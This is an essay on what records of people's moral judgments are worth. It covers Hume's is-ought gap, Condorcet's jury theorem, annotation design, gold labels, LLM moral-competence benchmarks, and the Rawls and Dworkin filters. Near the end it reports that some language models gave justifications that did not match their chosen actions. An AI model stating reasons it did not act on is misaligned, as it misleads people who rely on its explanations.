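# Correcting Records of People's Moral Judgments: Descriptive Data and Prescriptive Constraints

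## What separates a record of moral judgments from a moral standard?

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive ethics, the empirical study of what people judge right or wrong, from prescriptive ethics, also called normative ethics, which makes claims about what is right or what people ought to do. Its example of a descriptive claim is "People think abandoning babies is bad", which a survey could show to be false. The prescriptive counterpart is "Abandoning babies is bad", which a survey can't settle without further argument.

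The difference matters in practice because researchers now collect moral judgments in bulk. They ask members of the public which patients should get treatment first or whom a driverless car should spare, and they pay online workers to label thousands of everyday acts as fine or wrong. People who then want to use these records as a guide to what should happen find prejudice, mistakes and a lot of disagreement in them. To correct those faults, they first need some idea of what the records are worth.

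Social scientists also use "normative" to describe whatever most people do. Smoking in enclosed spaces was normative in that sense across much of the world, as Jiang and colleagues point out, even though it was harmful. Scharding and Warren (2023), in *When Are Norms Prescriptive?*, a review of research in business ethics, avoid the word because of this ambiguity and sort norms into behavioural, perceptual and prescriptive ones. One of their examples is a field experiment on late taxpayers. Telling people that nine in ten pay on time conveys a behavioural norm, while telling them that nine in ten agree everyone should pay on time conveys a perceptual norm, a fact about attitudes. A prescriptive norm needs a justification for paying on time that doesn't depend on how many people do it or agree with it.

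A record of moral judgments is descriptive data, like the perceptual norms. Each entry reports what a particular person judged, but that qualification is unwritten and easy to forget, and words like "should" and "wrong" make the record look like a set of prescriptions. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define their moral terms. It also lists eleven papers whose models judge new situations from purely empirical data, without an argument to justify doing so. Two of the eleven concern Delphi, an AI model of everyday moral judgment built by Jiang and colleagues. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions without endorsing them, and accept that treating the dominant opinion as binding would require additional arguments, which they do not offer.

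### From "is" to "ought"

Abandoned babies make a good test case, because people have not always given the same answer about them. Parents in many parts of the Roman Empire left unwanted newborns outdoors, very often to die. Harris (1994), in *Child-Exposure in the Roman Empire*, finds that they did this to large numbers of infants whose viability and legitimacy nobody doubted. There was dissent. Stoics in particular, and Jewish teaching of the period, insisted on keeping infants alive, or at least all the viable and legitimate ones. But people widely accepted the practice as unavoidable, and a legal ban came only late, probably in 374. (Accepting something as unavoidable is not quite approving of it, and a pollster offering only "fine" and "bad" would have lost the difference.)

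Anyone who thinks a practice can be wrong even while most people accept it already distinguishes a record of moral judgments from a moral standard. If the two were the same, exposing a baby would have been permissible under the early Roman emperors and become wrong only once enough people had changed their minds, and the Stoics who objected early would have been mistaken at the time. A thoroughgoing relativist can accept these conclusions.

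David Hume gave the problem its classic form in the eighteenth century. He complained that moral writers move from sentences joined by "is" to sentences joined by "ought" and never explain the step. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, his point was that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. Applied to a survey, the faulty argument runs:

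- Most people judge that exposing infants is wrong.
- Therefore exposing infants is wrong.

Deriving a moral standard from a record of moral judgments requires another premise, something like "whatever most people judge wrong is wrong". More survey data will not supply such a premise. A researcher could ask respondents whether the majority is usually right about morality, but their answers would only add more entries to the record.

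Hume's interpreters disagree about how strictly he meant to rule out inferring moral conclusions from facts. Some take him to deny only that demonstrative reasoning can reach moral conclusions, which leaves room for probable arguments. Others think he meant that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire moral ideas, and can then draw some moral conclusions from facts about how a character trait makes observers feel. On that reading, a record of what people disapprove of could be decent evidence for a moral conclusion, though the inference would still depend on a theory of what morality is.

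Some philosophers also doubt that description and prescription can be cleanly separated. Calling the killing of civilians "cruel" both describes and condemns it. Scharding and Warren answer that such words only imply a prescription, and that the implication can fail. For example, a manager who honestly tells a relative about her company's confidential strategy, so that the relative can decide whether to buy shares, acts honestly but unethically. This answer is more convincing for "honest" than for "cruel". The dispute hardly matters for a dataset, because the label "cruel" shows that somebody called the act cruel but not whether that person was right.

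In ordinary life, people infer what is moral from what is common or approved of without noticing that they are doing so. Scharding and Warren describe experiments in which Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) told participants about made-up behaviours such as "phooshing". Participants who heard that phooshing was common, or that it was socially desirable, inferred that it was morally appropriate, although the word refers to nothing. A person's recorded judgment about an act may therefore partly reflect a guess about what others do or approve of, which will cause problems for anyone who wants to aggregate such judgments.

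### Three views of what a record is worth

The missing premise can take at least three forms. They license quite different corrections.

On one view, there are moral facts that hold whether or not anyone agrees with them, and the record is noisy evidence of those facts. Jiang and colleagues, who take no side on the matter, illustrate the idea with people guessing how many marbles are in a jar. A single guess may be far off, but the average of many comes close. Correcting the record is then ordinary data cleaning. The researcher discards unreliable judgments, gives more weight to the good ones and averages what is left. The sole test of a correction is whether it brings the result nearer the truth, so nobody has a right to have their judgment included. The weakness of this view is that moral answers can't be checked the way marbles can be counted, so a researcher has to recognise good judges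 by indirect signs, such as whether they were calm and informed and had nothing to gain.

A constructivist thinks instead that people make moral standards by revising their judgments until they cohere (the best-known procedure is reflective equilibrium). The record supplies the judgments to be revised. A judgment may have to go because it does not fit with the rest, even though there is no independent fact that it gets wrong. Contradictions in the record are acceptable too. Some critics of Delphi argued that conflicting judgments could not serve even as a starting point for moral theory, and Jiang and colleagues reply that a finished set of principles has to be consistent but the inputs to it do not. A constructivist should worry more about a prejudice that nearly everybody holds, because it may fit with those people's other beliefs, and then coherence gives no reason to remove it.

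On the remaining view, the record is a verdict. It has authority because the people who made the judgments must live with the outcome, much as an election result binds even if the loser would have governed better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) draws this contrast for collective decisions in general. On an epistemic approach, all that matters is whether the group gets the right answer, while on a procedural one, participation rights and democratic legitimacy matter. The procedural approach permits very little correction. An analyst may fix a miscount, discard answers from people who misread the question, or go back for a group that the survey missed, but removing answers because they are morally mistaken would overrule the people who gave them. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge better than others, but he opposes handing decisions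 to them because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are, and those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Respondents could raise the same objection against a researcher who drops them for judging badly.

But a verdict has to come from a people, as in an election, where voters know that they are voting. An online worker who is paid a small fee to label an act "rude" has probably not been told that the label might bind anyone, and no constituency chose that worker to represent it. The problem is worse in the Roman case, because the infants had the most at stake and could not have answered any survey.

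### How far a majority can be trusted

Only the evidence view can be tested mathematically. The basic result, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose every judge has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one half, and the judges' chances of being right are statistically independent. Then, for groups of odd size (to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

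With 101 judges the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of 101. At *p* = 0.6 this comes to about 0.98. The expected number of correct judges is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority goes wrong only if the count falls some two standard deviations short. That is an impressive return from people who are individually wrong four times in ten. At *p* = 0.4, however, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and any single member picked at random would be a far better guide. Adding up votes magnifies whatever lean the judges already have.

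The theorem also assumes that one alternative is objectively correct, which *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls the main metaphysical assumption behind all such results. The correct answer need not be a moral fact that exists independently of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a morality constructed by society would also do, provided that society finished constructing it before the vote, because voters could then be right or wrong about it. If the voting is itself part of the construction, the theorem does not apply.

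Independence is the premise that real judges are most likely to violate. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other, but the same misleading evidence, the same language and concepts, or even the same heat in the room can still influence all of them. If one person is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too. Moral judgments seem especially vulnerable to this. Respondents who grew up in one society absorbed many of the same attitudes, and the phooshing experiments suggest that they also rely on the same impressions of what is normal.

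A natural repair is to hold the shared influences fixed and ask whether judges are independent given those influences. Often they are, but under some sets of influences most people do worse than a coin toss, so the competence premise fails. Dietrich (2008) argued that no notion of probability justifies both premises at once. A later version of the theorem, which he developed with Spiekermann, assumes only that circumstances are more likely to help the judges to any given degree than to mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups still do better on that assumption, but their reliability approaches a ceiling below certainty, equal to the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral.

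As an invented example, suppose the shared circumstances are helpful on three questions in four, where each judge is right with probability 0.7, and misleading on the fourth, where each judge is right with probability 0.3. Average competence is still 0.6 (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But a majority of 101 judges is now right about 75% of the time, compared with 98% for independent judges, and a million judges would do no better. On the misleading questions, a single judge is right 30% of the time and the majority of 101 almost never is, because aggregation removes the judges' independent errors and amplifies the one they share.

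If there are moral facts, and exposing healthy infants was wrong, then most Romans faced one of the misleading questions. Polling more of them would have made the wrong answer look more secure. The poll would not have revealed the error, because insight and a common upbringing can both produce a large majority. To tell which produced it, a researcher needs information about how people came to their judgments, or a moral premise from another source.

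Condorcet's theorem assumes equally competent judges. If new members are much less competent than the old ones, adding them can lower the group's reliability, even without shared error. This is an argument for a smaller and better record, but it depends on identifying the better judges, and the obvious proxies may mislead. The *Jury Theorems* entry gives the example of excluding citizens without a university education, who might be at least as competent as graduates.

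### Discarding, idealizing and overruling

Someone who sets out to correct a record can do three things to it. Suppose most Roman adults in a survey said that infant exposure was acceptable.

Discarding a judgment means removing it and leaving the others unchanged. Harris notes that exposure moved potential workers from freedom into slavery, so a surveyor might discard the answers of slave dealers, who had an interest in the supply of slaves. The surveyor would need a reason to distrust those particular answers, and discarding them does little to correct an error that the disinterested respondents share.

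Idealization replaces what people judged with what they would judge if they were better informed, more consistent or less partial. The surveyor might ask what the same Romans would have answered if they had learned what became of the exposed infants. Idealization can correct an error that everyone makes, and it keeps some connection to the respondents because the corrected answer is still meant to be theirs. But nobody has given that answer, so it has to be predicted, and somebody has to choose the conditions under which the respondents are imagined to judge.

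Overruling leaves the record unchanged but applies a constraint in its place, a prescriptive principle that can change or override what the recorded judgments support. For example, a constraint might forbid anyone to expose a viable infant, whatever the majority thinks. The fourth-century ban worked in roughly this way, though Harris adds that exposure did not cease. A constraint can correct an error that every respondent shares and would still share after any amount of reflection. Its authority must therefore come from outside the record, and those who regard the record as the people's verdict will want to know who imposed the constraint.

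## How do the question asked and the scoring rule shape the record?

Anyone correcting a record of moral judgments starts with the choices researchers made when they collected it. The researchers picked the cases, worded the question, recruited the respondents and decided how to turn a range of answers into one label. These choices determine whose views count and on what question, and they can change which acts are labelled "wrong" before anyone corrects the record.

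### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to label material that people disagree about, such as posts that may be hateful. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's creators write guidelines that express one belief, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it.

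The right policy depends on what the data is for. A researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones, because a model trained on the annotators' own opinions would enforce those opinions instead of the company's policy. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach superior. They criticize datasets that follow neither, where annotators get a few loose criteria, such as whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, and fill the gaps with their own views. The resulting labels don't capture the range of opinion or follow one rule consistently.

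To show the contrast, they had 60 British workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, label the same 200 Twitter posts. All the posts were ones on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Each group of 20 workers got different instructions:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
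| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The descriptive group had 74% agreement and a kappa of 0.20, which implies that annotators assigning labels at random, in the same overall proportions, would have agreed about 67% of the time.

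The control group's result is the most relevant to moral datasets. Its members answered a question that sounded objective and came with a definition, but they agreed with each other no more than people who had reported their feelings, and both groups were divided over much the same posts. Someone who asks online workers whether an act is "unethical", and adds a sentence defining the word, is probably collecting opinions even if they intend otherwise.

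The high agreement in the prescriptive group shows that the annotators could follow the guidelines, but not that the guidelines were right. A prejudiced definition of hate speech, spelled out in enough detail, might have produced the same 94%. Prescriptive annotation does put a belief in writing, so outsiders can read and challenge it. In descriptive annotation, two annotators may disagree because they hold different views or because one misread the post. Discarding the errors while keeping the dissent requires more information than the labels contain.

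### Judging facts and judging violations

Even when a rule is written down, a researcher can ask either whether somebody broke it or only about the facts it mentions, and work out the violations afterwards. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this choice makes a difference. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, pet rules for an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code named three features, any one of which counted as a violation. The pet code, for instance, ruled out dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

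In the descriptive condition, participants looked at a picture or a comment and answered yes or no for each feature, without seeing the rule. If a participant answered yes for at least one feature, the researchers recorded a violation. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people per condition labelled each item. The study recruited 3,373 participants.

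The two procedures gave different results, though logically they should have given the same ones. The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The descriptive condition mostly produced more violations. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less willing to say that the feature was present when they were judging a violation. For example, fewer people say a dog in a photograph is large when being large means that it breaks the rules. The gap was widest on disputed items. Among meals where at least a fifth of the descriptive labellers disagreed with the rest, 63% got significantly different labels in the two conditions.

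Balagopalan and colleagues ran another condition to test whether the descriptive group differed only because it lacked context. They told people what the features were for, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", and a significant gap remained. They suggest, but did not test, that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong finding of violation may harm somebody, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes a picture.

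They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against normative labels for unseen items. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants to reuse descriptive data for decisions. Getting from "is" to "ought" takes an extra premise. The researchers supplied an explicit rule as that premise, yet the conclusions still differed from those of people who applied the rule themselves. Answers collected for one purpose may not suit another, even when the words are identical. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train rule-enforcing systems on factual labels, but they can't prove it because companies disclose too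 little about their labelling.

"Harsher" here means harsher than the judgments of participants in the normative condition, which Balagopalan and colleagues treat as the target. A strict reader of the dress code could argue that those participants were too lenient and that the factual labels were accurate. The codes are too vague to settle this; they don't define "short skirt", for example. The study also leaves open whether a good judge establishes the facts first or reaches a verdict and then justifies it. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

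In their terms, both of Röttger and colleagues' policies count as descriptive, because an annotator who decides whether a post fits a definition of hate speech is reporting a feature of the post, not judging whether its author broke the platform's rules. Moral datasets may well have the same problem. "Was that rude?" and "Does she deserve blame for it?" are different questions, and a label collected for one may not answer the other.

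### Keeping the spread of verdicts

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) takes its cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with an abbreviation for one of five verdicts: the poster was wrong, the other party was, everybody was, nobody was, or there is too little information. The dataset holds 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight per anecdote. It records each anecdote's most common verdict and the count for every verdict, and models must predict the whole distribution. In one anecdote, the poster shut the door on an insurance salesperson who had not yet spoken, and all seven commenters blamed the salesperson.

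The cases come from people who post about their own quarrels, so the other party never gets to tell the story. This may help explain why 54% of the individual verdicts blame the other party and only 30% blame the poster. The verdicts also don't show how serious a wrong was, so Lourie and colleagues built a companion set of 10,000 pairs of acts, in which five Mechanical Turk workers per pair picked the less ethical act. Workers first had to pass a screening that estimated their reliability from how well they agreed with other workers. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, though it could also exclude someone with unusual but considered moral views.

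In their Scruples paper, Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate when applied to another. Vida and colleagues nonetheless include it among the eleven papers they criticise for drawing normative verdicts from descriptive data. Their survey also shows that respondents tend to come from a narrow pool. Of the 92 papers surveyed, 32 used data from Twitter and nine from Reddit. Among the 33 that named a language, three quarters worked with English.

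### What a majority label discards

Most datasets give each case a single gold label, the answer that counts as correct when somebody scores a model. Suppose that 100 people judge two acts as either wrong or fine. Fifty-five say it is wrong to skip a cousin's wedding for a concert, and 95 say it is wrong to take cash from a housemate's wallet. Under majority rule, both acts get the gold label "wrong", which doesn't show that people disagreed much more about the wedding.

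The theft label is more stable than the wedding label. If a dataset had only five annotators per case, drawn at random from a population with these splits, the majority would call the theft fine about 0.1% of the time and skipping the wedding fine about 41% of the time. The "correct answer" for the wedding would therefore depend heavily on which annotators were drawn.

Scoring against majority labels also hides differences between models. One model might put the probability of "wrong" at 95% for both acts, while another puts it at 55% for the wedding and 95% for the theft. Both predict the majority answer each time, so both score 100%. Cross-entropy, the main measure in Scruples, gives them different scores. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's actual answer, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On the theft, both models get a penalty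 of 0.20. On the wedding, the overconfident model gets 1.38 and the other gets 0.69, the lowest possible penalty with a 55–45 split.

Lourie and colleagues found that training on all the verdicts usually gave better forecasts by this measure than training on the majority verdict alone. They also adapted their models to separate uncertainty about a community's verdict from disagreement within the community, which a single probability combines. A forecast of 50% may mean that the community will be unanimous but either verdict is equally likely, or that the community is certain to split evenly.

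The damage is worse if the same people always lose the vote. If the same 45 annotators lost every 55–45 vote, the gold labels would never reflect their view. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. A majority vote among annotators who mostly belong to neither group could erase that pattern.

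A dataset that keeps the full counts of people's answers postpones the choice between them until somebody has to make a decision. A hospital with one liver, for example, still has to give it to one patient when the public is divided. Whoever decides can then explain why a bare majority was or wasn't enough. Keeping the full counts also doesn't correct an error that nearly everybody shares.

### What agreement with a gold label measures

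A model's score on a labelled test is usually the share of cases where its answer matches the gold label. This is a fair measure of how well the model predicts the annotators. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares this to predicting how people answer maths questions. A system that did so perfectly would repeat people's common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be good at maths.

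A little algebra shows how much an agreement score leaves open. Suppose that every case has a right answer and only two answers are possible. Let *e* be the share of cases with a wrong gold label, *d* the share on which the model disagrees with the gold label, and *x* the share on which the label is wrong and the model disagrees with it, so that the model is right. The model errs whenever it accepts a wrong label or rejects a right one, which gives

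true error rate = (*e* − *x*) + (*d* − *x*) = *e* + *d* − 2*x*.

If the annotators share a prejudice that makes 10% of the labels wrong, a model that agrees with 95% of the labels has a true error rate between 5% and 15%. A model that makes no mistakes scores 90%, lower than a model that copies every label, which scores 100% despite being wrong on 10% of the cases.

The test can't reveal *e*. Hiring more annotators with the same prejudice helps no more than polling more Romans would have, and neither does setting some cases aside as a fresh test, because the same people labelled those too. (For someone who regards the record as a verdict, *e* is close to zero by definition, and the objection has no force. It worries people who think that a majority can be morally mistaken.)

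### Testing reasons instead of verdicts

Several researchers have concluded that a test of moral competence in language models should look beyond verdicts. The best-known statement of this view is a roadmap that Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model that imitates the form of moral reasoning could do well on the usual tests without any stable commitments behind its answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further obstacles from the roadmap, that moral questions involve many interacting considerations and that a model may answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. UAB, the university of one of the co-authors,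 gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision for which people would want proof of competence first.

Kilov and colleagues scored answers on five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. In their first experiment, 590 members of the public compared pairs of answers to 12 published vignettes. None of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five abilities, and four did better at spotting relevant features, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each vignette. But published vignettes already leave out most irrelevant details. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people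 at spotting the relevant facts.

This approach improves on counting verdicts because it exposed a weakness that the older vignettes had hidden, but it still relies on human agreement to decide which answer is better. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of raters sided with the majority on each comparison. If all the raters overlook a consideration, an answer that raises it may score no higher, and they may even judge it confused.

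Experts could replace the public, as in *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026), which pairs moral dilemmas with rubrics by professional philosophers. Each rubric lists points that a good analysis should cover, and an automated judge checks a model's answer against each point. According to the 2025 preprint, the rubric writers were asked for criteria on whether the answer identifies the key considerations and the conflicts between them, and whether it avoids highlighting morally irrelevant factors. Models scored poorly, but Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute much of this to the rubrics. They found that 44% of the rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

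Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored around 70%. I am cautious about that comparison because a small Mistral model covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%.

A long list of considerations may match most of the points on someone else's list simply because it is long. The models' rubrics also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers', and we can't tell from the count whether those points were insights or padding.

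A gold rubric has thus replaced the gold label, but it also contains errors. Zhu and Lazar could catch the errors of form because the benchmark had a written standard for rubrics. That standard would not expose a consideration that all the philosophers wrongly dismissed. Chiu et al. avoid part of the difficulty in a separate set of 150 examples, which test whether a model can reason within five major ethical theories. The standard for these examples is explicit, as in prescriptive annotation, but someone still has to decide which theory should guide a decision.

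The reasons a model gives may also not be the ones that produced its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their justifications used the language that psychologists associate with the most mature stages of moral development, regardless of model size. In some models, the chosen action did not match the stated justification. A rubric that rewards good reasons would give such a model credit for reasons it had not acted on.

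Sensitivity tests come closest to avoiding the problem because they don't need gold verdicts. The tester changes a detail that should make no difference and checks whether the answer changes. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Such a test can expose a prejudice that every annotator shares. If changing a patient's race changes who gets treatment, something is wrong, no matter how many people would have made the same choice.

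*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, without any human baseline. This measure can't reproduce annotators' errors, but a model could presumably have well-structured commitments and still be prejudiced. A sensitivity test catches prejudice, provided the tester has already decided which details are irrelevant, and that decision is a moral premise that doesn't come from the record. A Roman tester might have considered an infant's legitimacy relevant to whether the parents could abandon it, and marked down any model that ignored legitimacy.

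## Which recorded judgments can be set aside as unreliable?

A researcher who drops every prejudiced answer from a survey and then reports that the public is unprejudiced has learned nothing about the public. The usual way to avoid this problem is to discard judgments because of how people reached them, regardless of their content. Courts do this when they dismiss a juror who is related to the defendant without asking how that juror would have voted. Philosophers have proposed several filters of this kind, and psychologists have tested how well the judgments of ordinary people and experts would pass them.

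### Competent judges and considered judgments

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) set out unusually detailed criteria for choosing people who judge well and then choosing among their judgments. He hoped to find principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying these people's verdicts, much as a logician might look for rules of evidence in how careful people weigh it.

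His competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, plus the particular facts of the case. The judge is also reasonable, which means using inductive logic to decide what to believe, looking for reasons on both sides, staying willing to reconsider, and allowing for personal prejudices. The judge also needs a sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. Nobody has experienced every human interest first-hand, so the judge must be able to imagine what an interest means to the people who have it, and must consider each one as carefully as if it were the judge's own.

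Competent people still judge badly when they are frightened or have money riding on the answer. Rawls therefore counts a judgment as "considered" only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for the verdict, for instance by being punished.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
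5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not work the verdict out by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. (Common-sense rules such as "keep your promises" are allowed.)

None of the conditions in these lists requires the judge to reach a particular conclusion. Rawls wants to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow it without being told to. If accepting the principle were part of what made them competent, their agreement would not be evidence for it. If someone defines a competent judge as a person who thinks race is irrelevant to medical treatment, then all competent judges think so by definition, and a racist could get the opposite result with the opposite definition. The condition about principles prevents the same circularity in individual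 judgments. A utilitarian who calculates every verdict from the greatest-happiness principle can't offer those verdicts as independent evidence for it.

These conditions exclude most of the records that researchers hold. The Reddit anecdotes in Scruples give only the poster's side of a quarrel, so nobody else has had a fair hearing. The requirement that conflicts be real excludes all hypothetical cases, including almost every vignette shown to online workers. The requirement of stability also excludes disputed cases, probably including a 55–45 split over skipping a cousin's wedding. Only a short list of uncontroversial verdicts remains, which is roughly what Rawls wanted, because he meant to draw principles from familiar cases and then test them on hard ones.

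The lists may be less neutral than they look. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome of the 1951 procedure is more doctrinaire than its promise of objectivity should have allowed. Rawls defends his criteria on the grounds that each trait helps people to find things out or to decide fairly, and that none is the privilege of a race or class. This defence works well for intelligence and knowledge of the facts, but less well for sympathy. Weighing every interest as if it were one's own is already a form of impartiality, and plenty of people think that they owe more to their families than to strangers. The sympathy requirement also leaves open whose interests count, so a Roman father could have carefully weighed the interests of every adult in his household without considering the newborn's.

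### Dworkin's test for a moral position

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a different reason to filter moral judgments. He was answering the judge Patrick Devlin in a dispute over homosexuality and the law. In 1957 a British committee under John Wolfenden had recommended that the law stop punishing private sexual relations between consenting homosexual adults, and Devlin criticised the recommendation. *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, on The Victorian Web, explains his argument that a shared morality holds a society together, so society must enforce it or risk collapse. Devlin looked for that morality in the strong feelings of the ordinary juror. Dworkin replied in "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals" (1966) that a widespread feeling, however strong, may not be a moral position at all. *Ronald Dworkin and the Defense of Homosexual Rights* (2015) traces Dworkin's long involvement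 with the issue back to that reply.

Dworkin imagines a man who plans to vote against a homosexual candidate because he believes homosexuality is immoral, and who must give reasons for that belief. If he says that homosexuals are not "real men", he shows prejudice, which Dworkin defines as relying on a reason that the ground rules of moral argument exclude. The most important of those rules forbids holding people morally inferior for traits they can't help. If the man says only that homosexuals make him sick, he is reporting an aversion. People feel disgust at what they think wrong, but that disgust can't be their reason for thinking it wrong. He might instead claim that homosexual acts weaken the body. Dworkin calls this rationalization if the claim is false and so implausible that the man would never accept such weak evidence on another subject. If he says that everybody knows it's a sin,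 he is parroting other people and has no position of his own.

The man must also live by whatever reason he gives. Someone who objects to any sex that cannot lead to children must object to contraception too. If he does and passes the other tests, he has a moral position, and Dworkin would have to argue with it on its merits.

The test for prejudice looks procedural but contains a moral rule. Holding people inferior for what they can't help breaks the ground rules only in a community that has a rule against it. In a society that ranks people by birth, "he was born a slave" would pass the test. Rawls discusses nearly the same rule, that nobody should be condemned for characteristics they could not have chosen to be without. He presents it as a principle that competent people often break and then accept once somebody points it out. Building it into the definition of competence would have created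 the circularity he wanted to avoid.

### One liver, four votes

Suppose that a hospital committee has one liver and two patients in equal need. One of them ruined his own liver by drinking and the other never drank. In this invented case, four members vote for the non-drinker:

| Member | Grounds | Rawls | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | Heard both sides and feels certain, but can't say why | Keep, if competent judges elsewhere agree | Discard: no reason |
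| An economist | Applies the principle that people should bear the costs of their choices, and would apply it to smokers and climbers too | Discard: worked out from a principle | Keep |
| The non-drinker's brother | Says that the drinker ignored years of warnings | Discard: stands to gain | Keep, if sincere and consistent |
| A clerk | Insists, against the hospital's own figures, that transplants never succeed in drinkers | Discard: ignored the facts | Discard: rationalization |

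The filters give the same result only for the clerk. They differ most sharply on the nurse, because Rawls expects a considered judgment to come without reasons. It states a preference in view of the facts, and the theorist supplies the principles later. Dworkin's only objection to the nurse's judgment is that it lacks reasons. The two disagree because they have different purposes. Rawls is gathering evidence for principles that nobody has formulated yet, and people who consciously applied a theory when judging would contaminate that evidence. Dworkin is asking what a government may cite when it sends someone to prison, since it owes the prisoner a reason.

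People who treat moral judgments as evidence of a fact will therefore lean towards Rawls, but a committee that has to write to the drinker's family may prefer Dworkin. Anyone who regards the vote as a verdict that is binding because of who took part has a further worry about both, since elections don't exclude voters for having an interest in the result.

Dworkin's test also requires information that most datasets lack. A worker who clicked "wrong" gave no reason, and may make one up if asked later. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Many condemned it and mentioned dangers that the story had ruled out. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often kept their verdict and admitted that they couldn't explain it. By Dworkin's standard, their answers were rationalizations.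 If the case had been real, a follower of Rawls might have kept the verdict and ignored the explanations.

### How often do order and wording decide the answer?

A calm, informed and disinterested judge can still give a different answer because of something trivial. Experimenters test for this by giving different groups of participants the same cases in a different order or in different words.

In a study by Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996), a man sells his car to Kathy and lies to her about a defect. Participants rated his conduct when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated the lie worse when Kathy was a friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports these figures in a review, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, and uses "framing" for effects of order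 as well as wording.

One might object that trained people would do better. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers against academics from other fields and people outside universities. Some of their scenarios compared doing harm with failing to prevent it. The table gives the share of each group who rated the act and the omission as equally good or bad in two scenarios, one about oxygen and one about a vest, as Demaree-Cotton reports it.

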